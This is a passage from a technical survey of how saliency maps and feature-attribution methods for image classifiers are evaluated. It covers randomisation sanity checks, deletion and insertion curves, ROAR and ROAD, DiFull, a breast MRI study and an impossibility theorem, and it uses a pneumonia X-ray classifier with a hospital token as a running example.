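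Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity between maps in several ways, including Spearman rank correlation and the structural similarity index (SSIM). Spearman rank correlation compares the rankings of pixels by score in two maps. It is 1 when the rankings are the same and about 0 when they are unrelated. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch, and is 1 for identical maps. The largest network tested was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet and randomised in 17 steps. The others were small networks that classified handwritten digits and items of clothing.

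The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM. Their maps did not change however much of the network was randomised. After training on shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation map changed but still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so a reader could easily have mistaken it for a sensible explanation.

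With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a junco, a small bird, was still visible in the maps after several blocks of the network had been randomised. The rank correlation with the original maps also stayed high when it was computed on absolute values. When the signs were kept, it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, so whether a pixel counted for or against the class had become arbitrary.

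This happens because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel value. Take three pixels with values 0, 0.1 and 1. Random gradients of 2, −1 and 1 give products of 0, −0.1 and 1. A second draw of −1, 2 and −1.5 gives 0, 0.2 and −1.5. The signs of the nonzero products flip, but both times the black pixel scores zero and the white pixel has the largest absolute value. A metal token in a dark corner would stand out in such a map even if the network had never been trained.

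Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured the effect of this factor by leaving it out of Integrated Gradients. On Inception, the SSIM between the original and randomised maps fell to almost half, and the maps looked random from the third randomised layer on. They recommend comparing maps with and without the factor. The map without it can help show whether the token stands out merely because it is bright. However, that map no longer satisfies completeness, so it can't show how many points of the pneumonia score the token accounts for.

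Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that Sundararajan and Taly objected in 2018 that Integrated Gradients passes the randomisation test if the signs are kept. This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't help someone looking at a map that shows only absolute values.

### The comparison with edge detectors

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness in an image, without using a classifier or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps of the same photographs and found a striking resemblance, closest for guided backpropagation and its variants. Because the edges of a bird lie on the bird, a reader who expects the classifier to rely on the bird will find such a map convincing.

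A very small network shows why edges appear in saliency maps. It slides one 3 by 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. A pixel away from the border affects nine ReLUs, and its gradient is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to the ones that are on. In a uniform area the nine ReLUs are all on or all off, so every pixel there gets the same gradient. At an edge some are on and some are off, so the gradient differs from its surroundings, even if the filter is random.

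The plain gradient also outlines edges in this network, although it passes the randomisation tests on larger networks. Resemblance to an edge detector is therefore a reason to test a method, but it is not enough to show that the method's maps don't depend on the network.

### Why altered backward rules fail

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proved that guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image in a simple network with random weights and enough filters.

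Suppose a layer applies a large set of random filters to one patch of the image. A ReLU switches on only for filters that match the patch to some degree, so each active filter is a mixture of the patch and random noise. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients from the layer above, so it adds up the active filters with positive weights. The noise averages out and the patch remains. The plain gradient adds them up with both positive and negative weights, so the patch cancels out and only noise is left. With 3 by 3 pixel colour filters, around a thousand are enough to bring the error below 0.1.

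Training changes this only in part. The first layers of a trained network typically respond to edges, so patches without edges drop out and the map becomes a partial copy of the image. In VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network, the units above the convolutional layers all produce nearly the same map, so the map hardly depends on the class it is meant to explain. Nie and colleagues made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

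In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) identified another reason that some versions of LRP fail. These versions pass down only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a non-negative matrix. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix, which turns every input into a multiple of the same vector, so every class gets the same map.

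This can happen quickly. For example, suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other unit in the layer below.

| Layers passed | Relevance for class A | Relevance for class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.504, 0.496 | 0.496, 0.504 |

Two classes that started with opposite relevance are almost indistinguishable after three layers. Negative shares can prevent this. With shares of 1.5 and −0.5, the relevance for class A goes from (1, 0) to (1.5, −0.5) and then to (2.5, −1.5), so the difference between the two classes grows.

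DeepLIFT was the only method with an altered backward rule to pass, because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, its maps converged as well. The basic LRP rule also avoids the problem, since it is equivalent to gradient times input in the networks they studied. LRP settings that give negative contributions enough weight avoid it too, but their maps are rather noisy.

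Sixt and colleagues tested the theory on 200 images by computing one map for the correct class and one for a randomly chosen class. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the affected methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. Sixt and colleagues suggest that researchers overlooked the problem because nobody knows what the correct map is, and because the usual test images contain a single object, so there is no second object for another class's map to highlight.

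They also confirmed that a bug in the 2018 code had kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when the early layers were randomised, so the original finding that these maps never change was too strong. Nie and colleagues had seen the guided backpropagation map blur when they randomised only the first convolutional layer of VGG-16. The maps depend on the early layers, which detect edges and textures, and depend little on the late layers, which turn those features into a diagnosis. The early layers may well respond to the rim of a metal token whether or not the pneumonia score depends on it.

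*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) views these maps more favourably. It argues that they show which input information the network uses in its decision rather than a score for each input, and notes that such methods have helped to detect spurious correlations. On this reading, a bright token is worth investigating, but its brightness doesn't measure how much it matters. An easy check is to compute a second map for an unrelated finding, such as a hernia. If the token is just as bright there, the map provides no information specific to pneumonia, although the token may still affect both scores.

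### The choice of task and network

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images partly explains the 2018 result. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. If a trained and an untrained network both respond to it, a correct method should highlight it in both, so similar maps don't show that the method is flawed.

They therefore designed tasks in which the trained and untrained networks should respond to different things. In one, they joined two small photographs, one from a group that included espresso and bananas and one from a group that included baboons and payphones. The label depended only on the photograph from the first group. The trained network classified about 77% of the images correctly. In their examples, both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network,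 but both the espresso and the baboon for the untrained one. They concluded that the tests give no reason to prefer the gradient to guided backpropagation.

The evidence consists of example maps judged by eye. It is more consistent with the theory than it may seem, because a network that never needs the baboon for any label can learn to filter it out in its early layers, and guided backpropagation depends on those layers. A harder case is a photograph with two objects that matter to different classes, like the cat and dog for which guided backpropagation gave nearly identical maps. Yona and Greenfeld show that guided backpropagation can reveal what a network has learned to ignore altogether, but a developer usually wants to know what affects a particular diagnosis.

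*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) applied the tests to networks that locate objects in an image, and found that the results depended more on the network than on the saliency method. Guided backpropagation did well on EfficientDet-D0, but only because that detector contains no ReLUs. The method changes only how gradients pass through ReLUs, so without them it is identical to the plain gradient. The same can happen with vision transformers, which typically use a smoother activation function. On an older detector, Faster R-CNN, randomising the weights produced a checkerboard pattern that kept the SSIM high. The study used 15 images and judged much of the change by eye, so it is better evidence that results vary between networks than of which detector is easiest to explain.

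### Noise, layer order and similarity scores

Binder and colleagues note that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP score badly on the randomisation test, yet beat the gradient when researchers blur the highlighted regions and record how far the prediction falls. They attribute much of this discrepancy to how the test measures similarity and the order in which it randomises the layers.

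For two patches A and B, the SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both patches are independent noise, the expected covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. A program that ignored the network and drew a new random picture each time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so part of the gradient's good result may come from its speckle.

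The order of randomisation matters because the lower layers remain intact at first. If they don't respond to the surface of a lake, random layers above them can't make the network respond to it, so an accurate map should leave the lake blank both before and after the upper layers are randomised. Strong features also tend to stay important. Suppose one set of units is at least ten times as active as another set of the same size, and both feed into a unit with random weights. Binder and colleagues proved that when the strong set's contribution is positive, the weak set's contribution exceeds it at most about 3% of the time.

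Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, preserve even more. In ResNet-34, randomising one late layer left the class scores significantly correlated with the originals. An accurate map should therefore hardly change, but the test would penalise it for staying the same.

Five of the critique's six authors had helped to devise LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome, but readers can check the arguments about noise and skip connections independently. The authors would still use the test to check whether randomisation changes the maps at all, but not to rank the methods that pass.

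### What a pass means now

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two revised versions of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT) in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One of them, Smooth MPRT, randomises the layers from the bottom up and compares maps averaged over 50 noisy copies of the image. Gradient-based methods did worse once the averaging had removed some of their speckle. The largest gap in SSIM between methods narrowed only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise explained only part of the gap.

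Efficient MPRT avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It randomises the whole network at once and computes

(H_random − H_trained) / H_trained,

where H is the entropy of the map's values. Entropy is low when most pixels have similar scores and high when the scores are widely spread. A random network should give a less orderly map, so a larger rise counts as better. If the entropy goes from 2 to 3, for example, the result is 0.5. A map that is already noisy has less room to rise, so this version seems to put noisy methods at a disadvantage where the original favoured them.

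Under Efficient MPRT, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the best-known result of 2018. No method was best on every dataset and network. Hedström and colleagues also included a method that assigned scores at random, and in some settings it ranked above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP, though by small margins. When they measured the reliability of the three versions of the test, all scored between about 0.52 and 0.74, where 1 is perfect. These results give little reason to trust the ranking of methods.

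All the real saliency methods changed to some degree when the network was randomised, so they all pass the yes-or-no test that Binder and colleagues recommend. The test therefore no longer distinguishes between the methods people use.

Researchers still run the test on new methods. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces masks meant to show which pixels are sufficient, and compares the masks of a trained network with those of a fully randomised one on 100 ImageNet images. The correlation was 0.278, and the overlap between the selected regions was only 0.042. Randomising the whole network at once avoids the problem with layer order, and the low overlap is good evidence that the masks depend on the learned weights. However, researchers have not agreed how low these figures must be for a method to pass.

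Other recent work relies on these tests more than the critics would accept. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the objections to top-down randomisation, but still randomises the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16 and uses the similarity of the maps to compare versions of its method. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tested a method for explaining the distance between two inputs in a network's internal representation. At one step of the test, the correlation between the original and new maps was 0.02 when the layers were shuffled from the top down, −0.18 when they were shuffled from the bottom up, and 0.92 when only one layer was shuffled. The same method could therefore look excellent or poor depending on which order was reported.

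Passing the randomisation test shows that the map depends on learned weights somewhere in the network, but not that the map shows what the class score depends on. For example, a map of where the first layer responds most strongly would change completely if that layer were randomised, yet it would contain nothing about pneumonia. Failing the test is more informative, provided that the randomisation changed the network's output and the comparison kept the signs of the map's values. A method whose maps don't change under those conditions should not be used to look for shortcuts.

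### Small changes to the image

Saliency maps can also be too sensitive. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed in 2017 that slight changes to an image can alter its map while the predicted class stays the same. Dombrowski and colleagues showed in 2019 that someone can manipulate the map by making nearly invisible changes to the image. Kokhlikyan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of smoothness in the functions involved.

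A max-pooling unit, which outputs its largest input, is enough to produce the effect. Suppose the inputs are the brightness of the token and the brightness of the hospital's printed text.

| | Token 0.501, text 0.500 | Token 0.500, text 0.501 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.501 | 0.501 |
| Gradient | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.501, 0 | 0, 0.501 |
| Shapley values | 0.251, 0.250 | 0.250, 0.251 |

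The change is smaller than one brightness level in an ordinary image file, and the output is the same, but the gradient and Integrated Gradients shift all the credit from the token to the text. The gradient is correct both times, because only the brighter mark affects the output at that point. It would be wrong, though, to conclude from the first map that the network ignores the text. The Shapley values hardly change, because they also account for what each mark would do without the other.

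One remedy is to smooth the network. Kokhlikyan and colleagues replaced ReLUs and max-pooling with smooth approximations, and found that Integrated Gradients then predicted the effect of changes to the image more accurately. For the pooling unit, a smooth maximum is

(1/β) log(exp(βx₁) + exp(βx₂)).

With β = 10, the gradients become about 0.5025 and 0.4975 in the first column, and the reverse in the second. But the output also rises from 0.501 to about 0.570. The map is steadier partly because it describes a slightly different network, so a developer who smooths a classifier only to explain it should check that its predictions have not changed.

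### Shifted pixels and altered networks

Kindermans and colleagues (2017) used a change that cannot affect the prediction. Suppose one pneumonia network takes pixel values from 0 to 1. A second takes the same values minus 0.5, and the constants in its first layer are adjusted to cancel the shift. Both networks produce the same score and gradients for every X-ray.

Gradient times input gives different maps for the two networks. If the gradient at a pixel is 2, a black pixel scores 0 in the first network and −1 in the second, and a white pixel scores 2 and 1. Dark lung tissue is therefore blank in the first map but counts as evidence against pneumonia in the second. Integrated Gradients gives matching maps if the baseline is shifted along with the input. If both networks use a baseline of zeros, the maps differ because zero represents black in the first network and mid-grey in the second.

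*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes any change in the map under such a shift as unwanted sensitivity, because the model's behaviour is the same by design. That seems too strict for Integrated Gradients, since the two maps compare the image with different baselines and both can be correct. The test is a good reason to describe the baseline by its appearance rather than as "zero".

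Changing the network's weights can have a similar effect. In 2019, Heo, Joo and Moon fine-tuned classifiers so that their saliency maps became misleading while their accuracy barely fell. Sixt and colleagues mention that a slight change of architecture can alter Grad-CAM maps arbitrarily, and that a biased classifier can be built so that LIME and SHAP don't detect its bias. This is possible because LIME and SHAP run the network on artificially altered inputs, and it can behave differently on these than on real ones.

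In all of these cases, many different maps are compatible with the same predictions on real images. A map that shows no shortcut is therefore weak evidence that the classifier has none, especially if the map comes from a supplier who wants the classifier to pass an audit.

### When nobody is trying to deceive

Engineers debugging their own classifier don't face an attacker searching for the worst possible change, so the attacks overstate the everyday risk. Some instability occurs even without an attacker, and the remedy depends on the cause.

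LIME, KernelSHAP and the related method RISE estimate their scores from random masks. Sarpong and Commey list the resulting variation among the common failures of attribution methods. If two runs on the same X-ray and the same network give different results for the token, the difference is estimation error, and using more masks will reduce it. A single run does not show how large the error is.

Preprocessing is another ordinary cause of differences between maps. Hospitals may centre pixel values differently, and the example of the shifted network shows that this alone can change a map. If a map looks different after a software update, the preprocessing and the baseline are worth checking before concluding that the classifier has changed.

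Stability under retraining is harder to interpret. Suppose the token and the text always appear together in the training images. One training run may produce a network that relies on the token, and another may produce one that relies on the text. Even if the two networks give the same prediction for every image in the collection, their maps should differ. A method that gave both networks the same map would be stable but wrong about at least one of them. Painting out only the token would distinguish the networks, because the score would fall in the first and stay the same in the second.

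## Whether highlighted pixels are the ones the model uses

For debugging, a saliency map has to be faithful, meaning that if it highlights the token, the pneumonia score should depend on the token. A map can depend on the network's learned weights and stay the same from one run to the next without being faithful. Faithfulness is hard to check because nobody has the correct map, and boxes drawn by radiologists don't show what the network uses. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) therefore proposed changing the highlighted pixels and measuring how the network's output changes.

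### Deletion and insertion curves

For the deletion measure, a program removes pixels from most to least important and records the probability of the class after each step. It then computes the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed. If the highlighted pixels matter, the probability falls early and the area is small. For the insertion measure, the program starts with an image that has lost its detail and restores pixels in the same order, so a large area is better.

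The two measures treat redundant cues differently. Take the X-ray on which either the token or the text is enough to raise the score from 0 to 1, and divide it into four equal regions:

| Order of regions in the map | Score during deletion | Deletion area | Score during insertion | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token, text, lung, heart | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.375 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.875 |
| Token, lung, heart, text | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.875 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.875 |

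The first map scores better on deletion because it highlights both marks. Both maps get the best possible score on insertion, although the second ranks the text last. A map like DD-CAM's, which may give all the weight to one sufficient mark, can therefore score very well on insertion. Both measures use only the order of the pixels, so attributions of 0.9 and 0.1 for the two marks score the same as 0.51 and 0.49.

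*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion because deletion's first steps stay close to the original image, whereas insertion starts from an image unlike any the network was trained on. In its tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, making the map more detailed by dividing the image into a finer grid improved the paper's method on deletion area, from 0.097 to 0.090, but worsened it on insertion area, from 0.402 to 0.340.

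Both measures are still widely used. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score, and its method searches for the pixel order that does best on these curves. A good score for such a method shows that the search worked, but it is poor independent evidence of faithfulness. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports both areas but omits average drop, on which DD-CAM did well, because later research found a flaw in that measure.

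### Replacement values and step size

Removing a pixel means replacing it with something else, and the replacement can itself be evidence for a class. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may label an oval region restored on a plain canvas as a balloon. They therefore start insertion from a blurred image, which has no sharp edges. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer what was in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

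Other papers use different replacements. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) uses blur for deletion as well, and *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its results over black, mean-coloured and blurred replacements. Averaging makes the result less dependent on one arbitrary choice, though all three may produce unrealistic images. On a chest X-ray, replacing pixels with black has the same drawback as using black as a baseline. It can make a map that highlights the token look better than one that highlights the lungs, even if the network uses both.

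Changing the number of pixels removed at each step can also reverse the ranking of two maps. Suppose the token and the text each cover 1% of the image and each add 0.5 to the score. Map A places the token in the top 1% of pixels and the text between 5% and 6%. Map B places the token between 3% and 4% and the text between 4% and 5%.

| | Deletion area, 1% steps | Deletion area, 5% steps |
|---|---|---|
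| Map A | 0.030 | 0.050 |
| Map B | 0.040 | 0.025 |

With small steps, map A scores better because it ranks the token near the top. With 5% steps, map B scores better because by the first measurement, both marks have been removed under map B but only one under map A. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* removes 1.8% of the pixels at a time, but other studies use 5%. A token smaller than one step is hard to evaluate this way.

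A low deletion area may also just mean that the damaged input confuses the network. In *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, He, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a network that detects security flaws in program code. Deleting the 20% of words ranked highest by either of two attribution methods lowered the score by about 72%, but deleting a random 20% lowered it by 88%. A random choice of words can't be a good explanation, so a large drop is weak evidence for an attribution method unless it is compared with the drop from random deletion.

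### Removing pixels and retraining

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the damage itself. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network trained from scratch on the damaged photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to classify them remained.

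Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop counts as better.

They repeated this for several fractions of pixels and trained five networks each time. None of the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did better than a random ranking of pixels or an edge detector. SmoothGrad did not help either, but two of its variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

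Hooker and colleagues showed why retraining matters with an artificial dataset in which only 4 of the 16 features were informative. They removed features in the order given by the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 uninformative ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the informative features had been removed first, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 uninformative features were gone.

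But ROAR evaluates a map of one network by training another, which is a serious problem when the fault is a shortcut. Suppose the token alone predicts the diagnosis correctly on 90% of X-rays and a shadow on the lung does so on 95%, and the original network uses only the token. Removing the pixels a correct map highlights takes away the token, so the new network learns the shadow and gets 95%. If a wrong map highlights the shadow instead, the new network learns the token and gets 90%, and ROAR rates the wrong map higher because accuracy is lower. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network changes and that accuracy may not fall until all redundant features are gone. They recommend removing several fractions of the pixels, but in this example that would help only once the removed pixels included both cues.

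Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that ROAR also favours certain shapes of removed region. On a collection of bird photographs, a retrained network had 71% accuracy after removing a random half of the pixels, but 28% after removing a random rectangle of the same area. Neither choice depends on the network being explained, so the whole difference comes from the shape. A rectangle can cover the bird, whereas removing scattered pixels leaves enough of it to recognise.

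Blurring a saliency map makes the removed areas more compact, and it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Song and colleagues point out that blurring can't add information about the network, because it uses only the map. But averaging a noisy measurement can make it more accurate without adding information, so the blurred map may still be better. The random rectangles are stronger evidence against ROAR, because they contain no information about the network.

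### Hiding the shape of the removed area

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, identified another way that shape affects ROAR. If the filler is a single colour, a retrained network can detect where pixels were removed. Suppose two hospitals put their tokens in different corners. Removing the pixels that a good map highlights erases the tokens, but the network can still identify the hospital from the position of the hole. Accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the map a poor score.

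They describe the effect with mutual information, I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask that records which pixels are gone, and x′ the altered image:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side determines how well a retrained network can do. The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixel values add about the class once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information about the class in the mask itself. The third would offset the second, but it is zero if the network can recover the mask from the altered image. In an experiment on small photographs in ten classes, a network trained only on masks reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images.

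ROAD (remove and debias) makes the holes harder to see by replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbours are missing too, ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. The altered images are natural enough that ROAD can skip the retraining.

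Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. When they replaced the removed pixels with a constant value, the two rankings had a rank correlation of about 0. With their new filler, the correlation was 0.61 when they retrained the model and 0.58 when they didn't. Skipping retraining cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

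Two tests can agree because they share a bias, so better agreement does not prove that the rankings are right. Song and colleagues found that blurring the maps improved the ROAD result in 78 of 81 comparisons. The filler may contribute to this. If a map covers the whole token, the filler replaces it using the surrounding pixels, but if the map covers only the middle, the filler restores the middle from the token's bright rim and the score barely changes.

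### Regions that cannot affect the score

All these tests estimate importance by altering the image. Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, instead altered the network so that part of the right answer is certain. Their test, DiFull, puts four photographs in a 2 by 2 grid. The network processes each photograph separately, and each has its own final classification stage, so the score for the top-left photograph cannot depend on the other three. Any attribution outside the top left is an error. The test measures

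(positive attribution inside the correct cell) / (positive attribution in the whole grid),

which is 1 for a perfect map and 0.25 for one that spreads its attribution evenly.

Grad-CAM highlighted both the top-left and bottom-right photographs, which show the same class, although only one could affect the score. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, so a feature that matters in one place is also highlighted elsewhere. On an X-ray, it might also highlight a round electrode that the network ignores, because the electrode resembles the token. RISE gave noisy results because pixels outside the correct cell often share a random mask with pixels inside it.

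The gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation scored nearly perfectly on DiFull. The test's design explains this, since a region with no connection to the score has a gradient of zero. Guided backpropagation did well even though its maps depend little on a network's late layers. DiFull can show that a method marks regions that can't affect the score, but as Rao and colleagues acknowledge, it can't check which pixels matter inside the correct cell. For example, a token and a lung in the same X-ray are both in that cell, so DiFull can't show which one the model uses.

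Rao and colleagues also found that some comparisons between methods are unfair, because Grad-CAM usually explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer, whereas Integrated Gradients usually explains all of it. On ordinary grids, where every photograph can affect every score, Integrated Gradients did poorly when it explained the whole network, but about as well as Grad-CAM when both explained only the part after that layer.

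### A breast MRI classifier tested in 2026

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, applied deletion and insertion to a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or no lesion. They compared four ways of removing patches, 5% at a time. Three replace each patch with a constant: a value far below the normal range ("black"), one far above it ("white"), or the lowest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, leaves the patch out of the transformer's attention calculations, so it needs no replacement value.

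The table shows deletion areas for some of the methods, and a lower area is better. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM combine attention weights with the gradients of the class score.

| Order of removal | Black | Lowest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
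| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best method beat a random order by only 0.009, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best methods beat random by 0.176 and HiResCAM beat it by 0.095. Poolpol and colleagues attribute the small differences under constant replacement to images so unnatural that the network fails whichever patches are missing. They prefer attention masking, partly because it separates the methods more clearly. Clear separation doesn't prove accuracy, but attention masking has the real advantage of not having to invent any image content.

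They conclude that the ranking depends strongly on the procedure. The evidence supports this well for the comparison with random removal, but less well for the top two places. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout swap places between columns, but their 95% confidence intervals overlap in every column. The intervals also overlap when only the first 30% of removals count, where Gradient Attention Rollout leads by 0.110 to 0.117.

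Computing a map for one specific class made a larger difference. Plain attention maps are the same for every class, so Poolpol and colleagues also averaged the gradient-based maps over the three classes for a fair comparison. This raised Grad-CAM's deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than the 0.407 for plain attention from the last layer. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore came from being computed for a specific class.

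The maps' appearance did not predict these results well. On a malignant scan, all the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion, although their deletion areas differed considerably. On a scan without a lesion, the two leading methods produced visibly different maps.

The study tested one network on 116 scans, and the network's accuracy was only 57%. A faithful map should describe a weak classifier as accurately as a strong one, but the ranking may not hold for other networks. Khadka and colleagues found that Grad-CAM did badly on two other vision transformers, as measured by average drop.

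### An impossibility theorem for Integrated Gradients and SHAP

Some questions cannot be answered from a saliency map, even with better measurements. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods with two properties. Let Φⱼ(f, μ, x) be the attribution of feature j for a model f, an input x and a baseline distribution μ, which may be a single image.

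- **Completeness.** The attributions sum to f(x) − E[f(X)], where E[f(X)] is the average output over inputs X drawn from μ.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), then the attribution of feature j is the same as if fⱼ were the whole model.

SHAP has both properties in its usual form, which fills in hidden features without regard to correlations. Integrated Gradients has both for suitably smooth models. The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, LIME or Grad-CAM.

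Someone might want to know how the score responds when feature j changes by up to δ while the others stay fixed. The null hypothesis might be that the score stays level, and the alternative that it rises. The person looks at the attributions and rejects the null hypothesis with some probability. **Specificity** is the lowest probability of correctly keeping the null hypothesis across all models for which it is true. **Sensitivity** is the lowest probability of correctly rejecting it across all models for which the alternative is true.

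The theorem needs two assumptions:

1. The feature can vary continuously over an interval wider than xⱼ ± δ, and the baseline distribution has some probability in the part of that interval beyond xⱼ ± δ.
2. The set of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave in either of the two ways within xⱼ ± δ and continue outside it in straight pieces. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this.

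Under these assumptions, for every complete and linear method and every way of using its attributions,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Someone who ignores the map and rejects the null hypothesis at random 30% of the time does equally well, with a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7.

The proof constructs two models, one for each hypothesis, that differ near x but have the same attributions. Each model is a function g of feature j alone that behaves as its hypothesis describes near xⱼ and follows a straight line outside xⱼ ± δ. The slope of the line affects the model's average output over the baseline distribution, so for any number φ, some slope makes this average exactly g(xⱼ) − φ. Both models use the same φ. Since each model depends only on feature j, linearity and completeness give that feature an attribution of g(xⱼ) − (g(xⱼ) − φ) = φ and every other feature 0. The attributions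 are therefore identical, and the person rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability p for both models. Specificity is at most 1 − p and sensitivity is at most p, so they sum to at most 1.

### The theorem in one dimension

Let x be the token's brightness, where 0 means no token and 1 is its usual brightness, and let the baseline be 0. One network computes f(x) = x. Another computes a function h that rises from 0 to 2 at x = 0.5 and then falls with a slope of −2.

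| Brightness x | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 |
| h(x) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 |

For f, the slope is 1 all the way from the baseline, so Integrated Gradients gives the token an attribution of 1. For h, the slope is 4 for the first half of the path and −2 for the second, which averages to 1, so the token gets the same attribution. But making the token slightly brighter raises f's score and lowers h's, so a positive attribution doesn't mean that increasing a feature increases the score. The plain gradient distinguishes the networks here, because it is 1 for f and −2 for h.

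The same construction shows that a feature can affect the network's output and still get an attribution of zero. If a function is 1 at x = 0, dips, and climbs back to 1 at x = 1, its attribution is 0 even if it is steep at x = 1. Two networks can also have identical outputs near the input and get different attributions. A function that equals x near 1 but is −4 at the baseline gets an attribution of 5, while one that equals x everywhere gets 1.

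Integrated Gradients does correctly measure the effect of removing the token, which lowers both f and h by 1. Someone looking for a shortcut often wants to know this effect, whereas the theorem concerns changes too small to reach the baseline. With several features, however, a map may not show the effect of removing one. When the token and the text are each sufficient, both get 0.5, but removing just one changes nothing.

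### Whether the theorem matters in practice

The theorem is a worst-case result. Training may rarely produce networks like h, and a map could be informative about the networks it usually produces. For instance, if the score never changes direction between the baseline and x, a single feature's attribution can't have the opposite sign to its slope.

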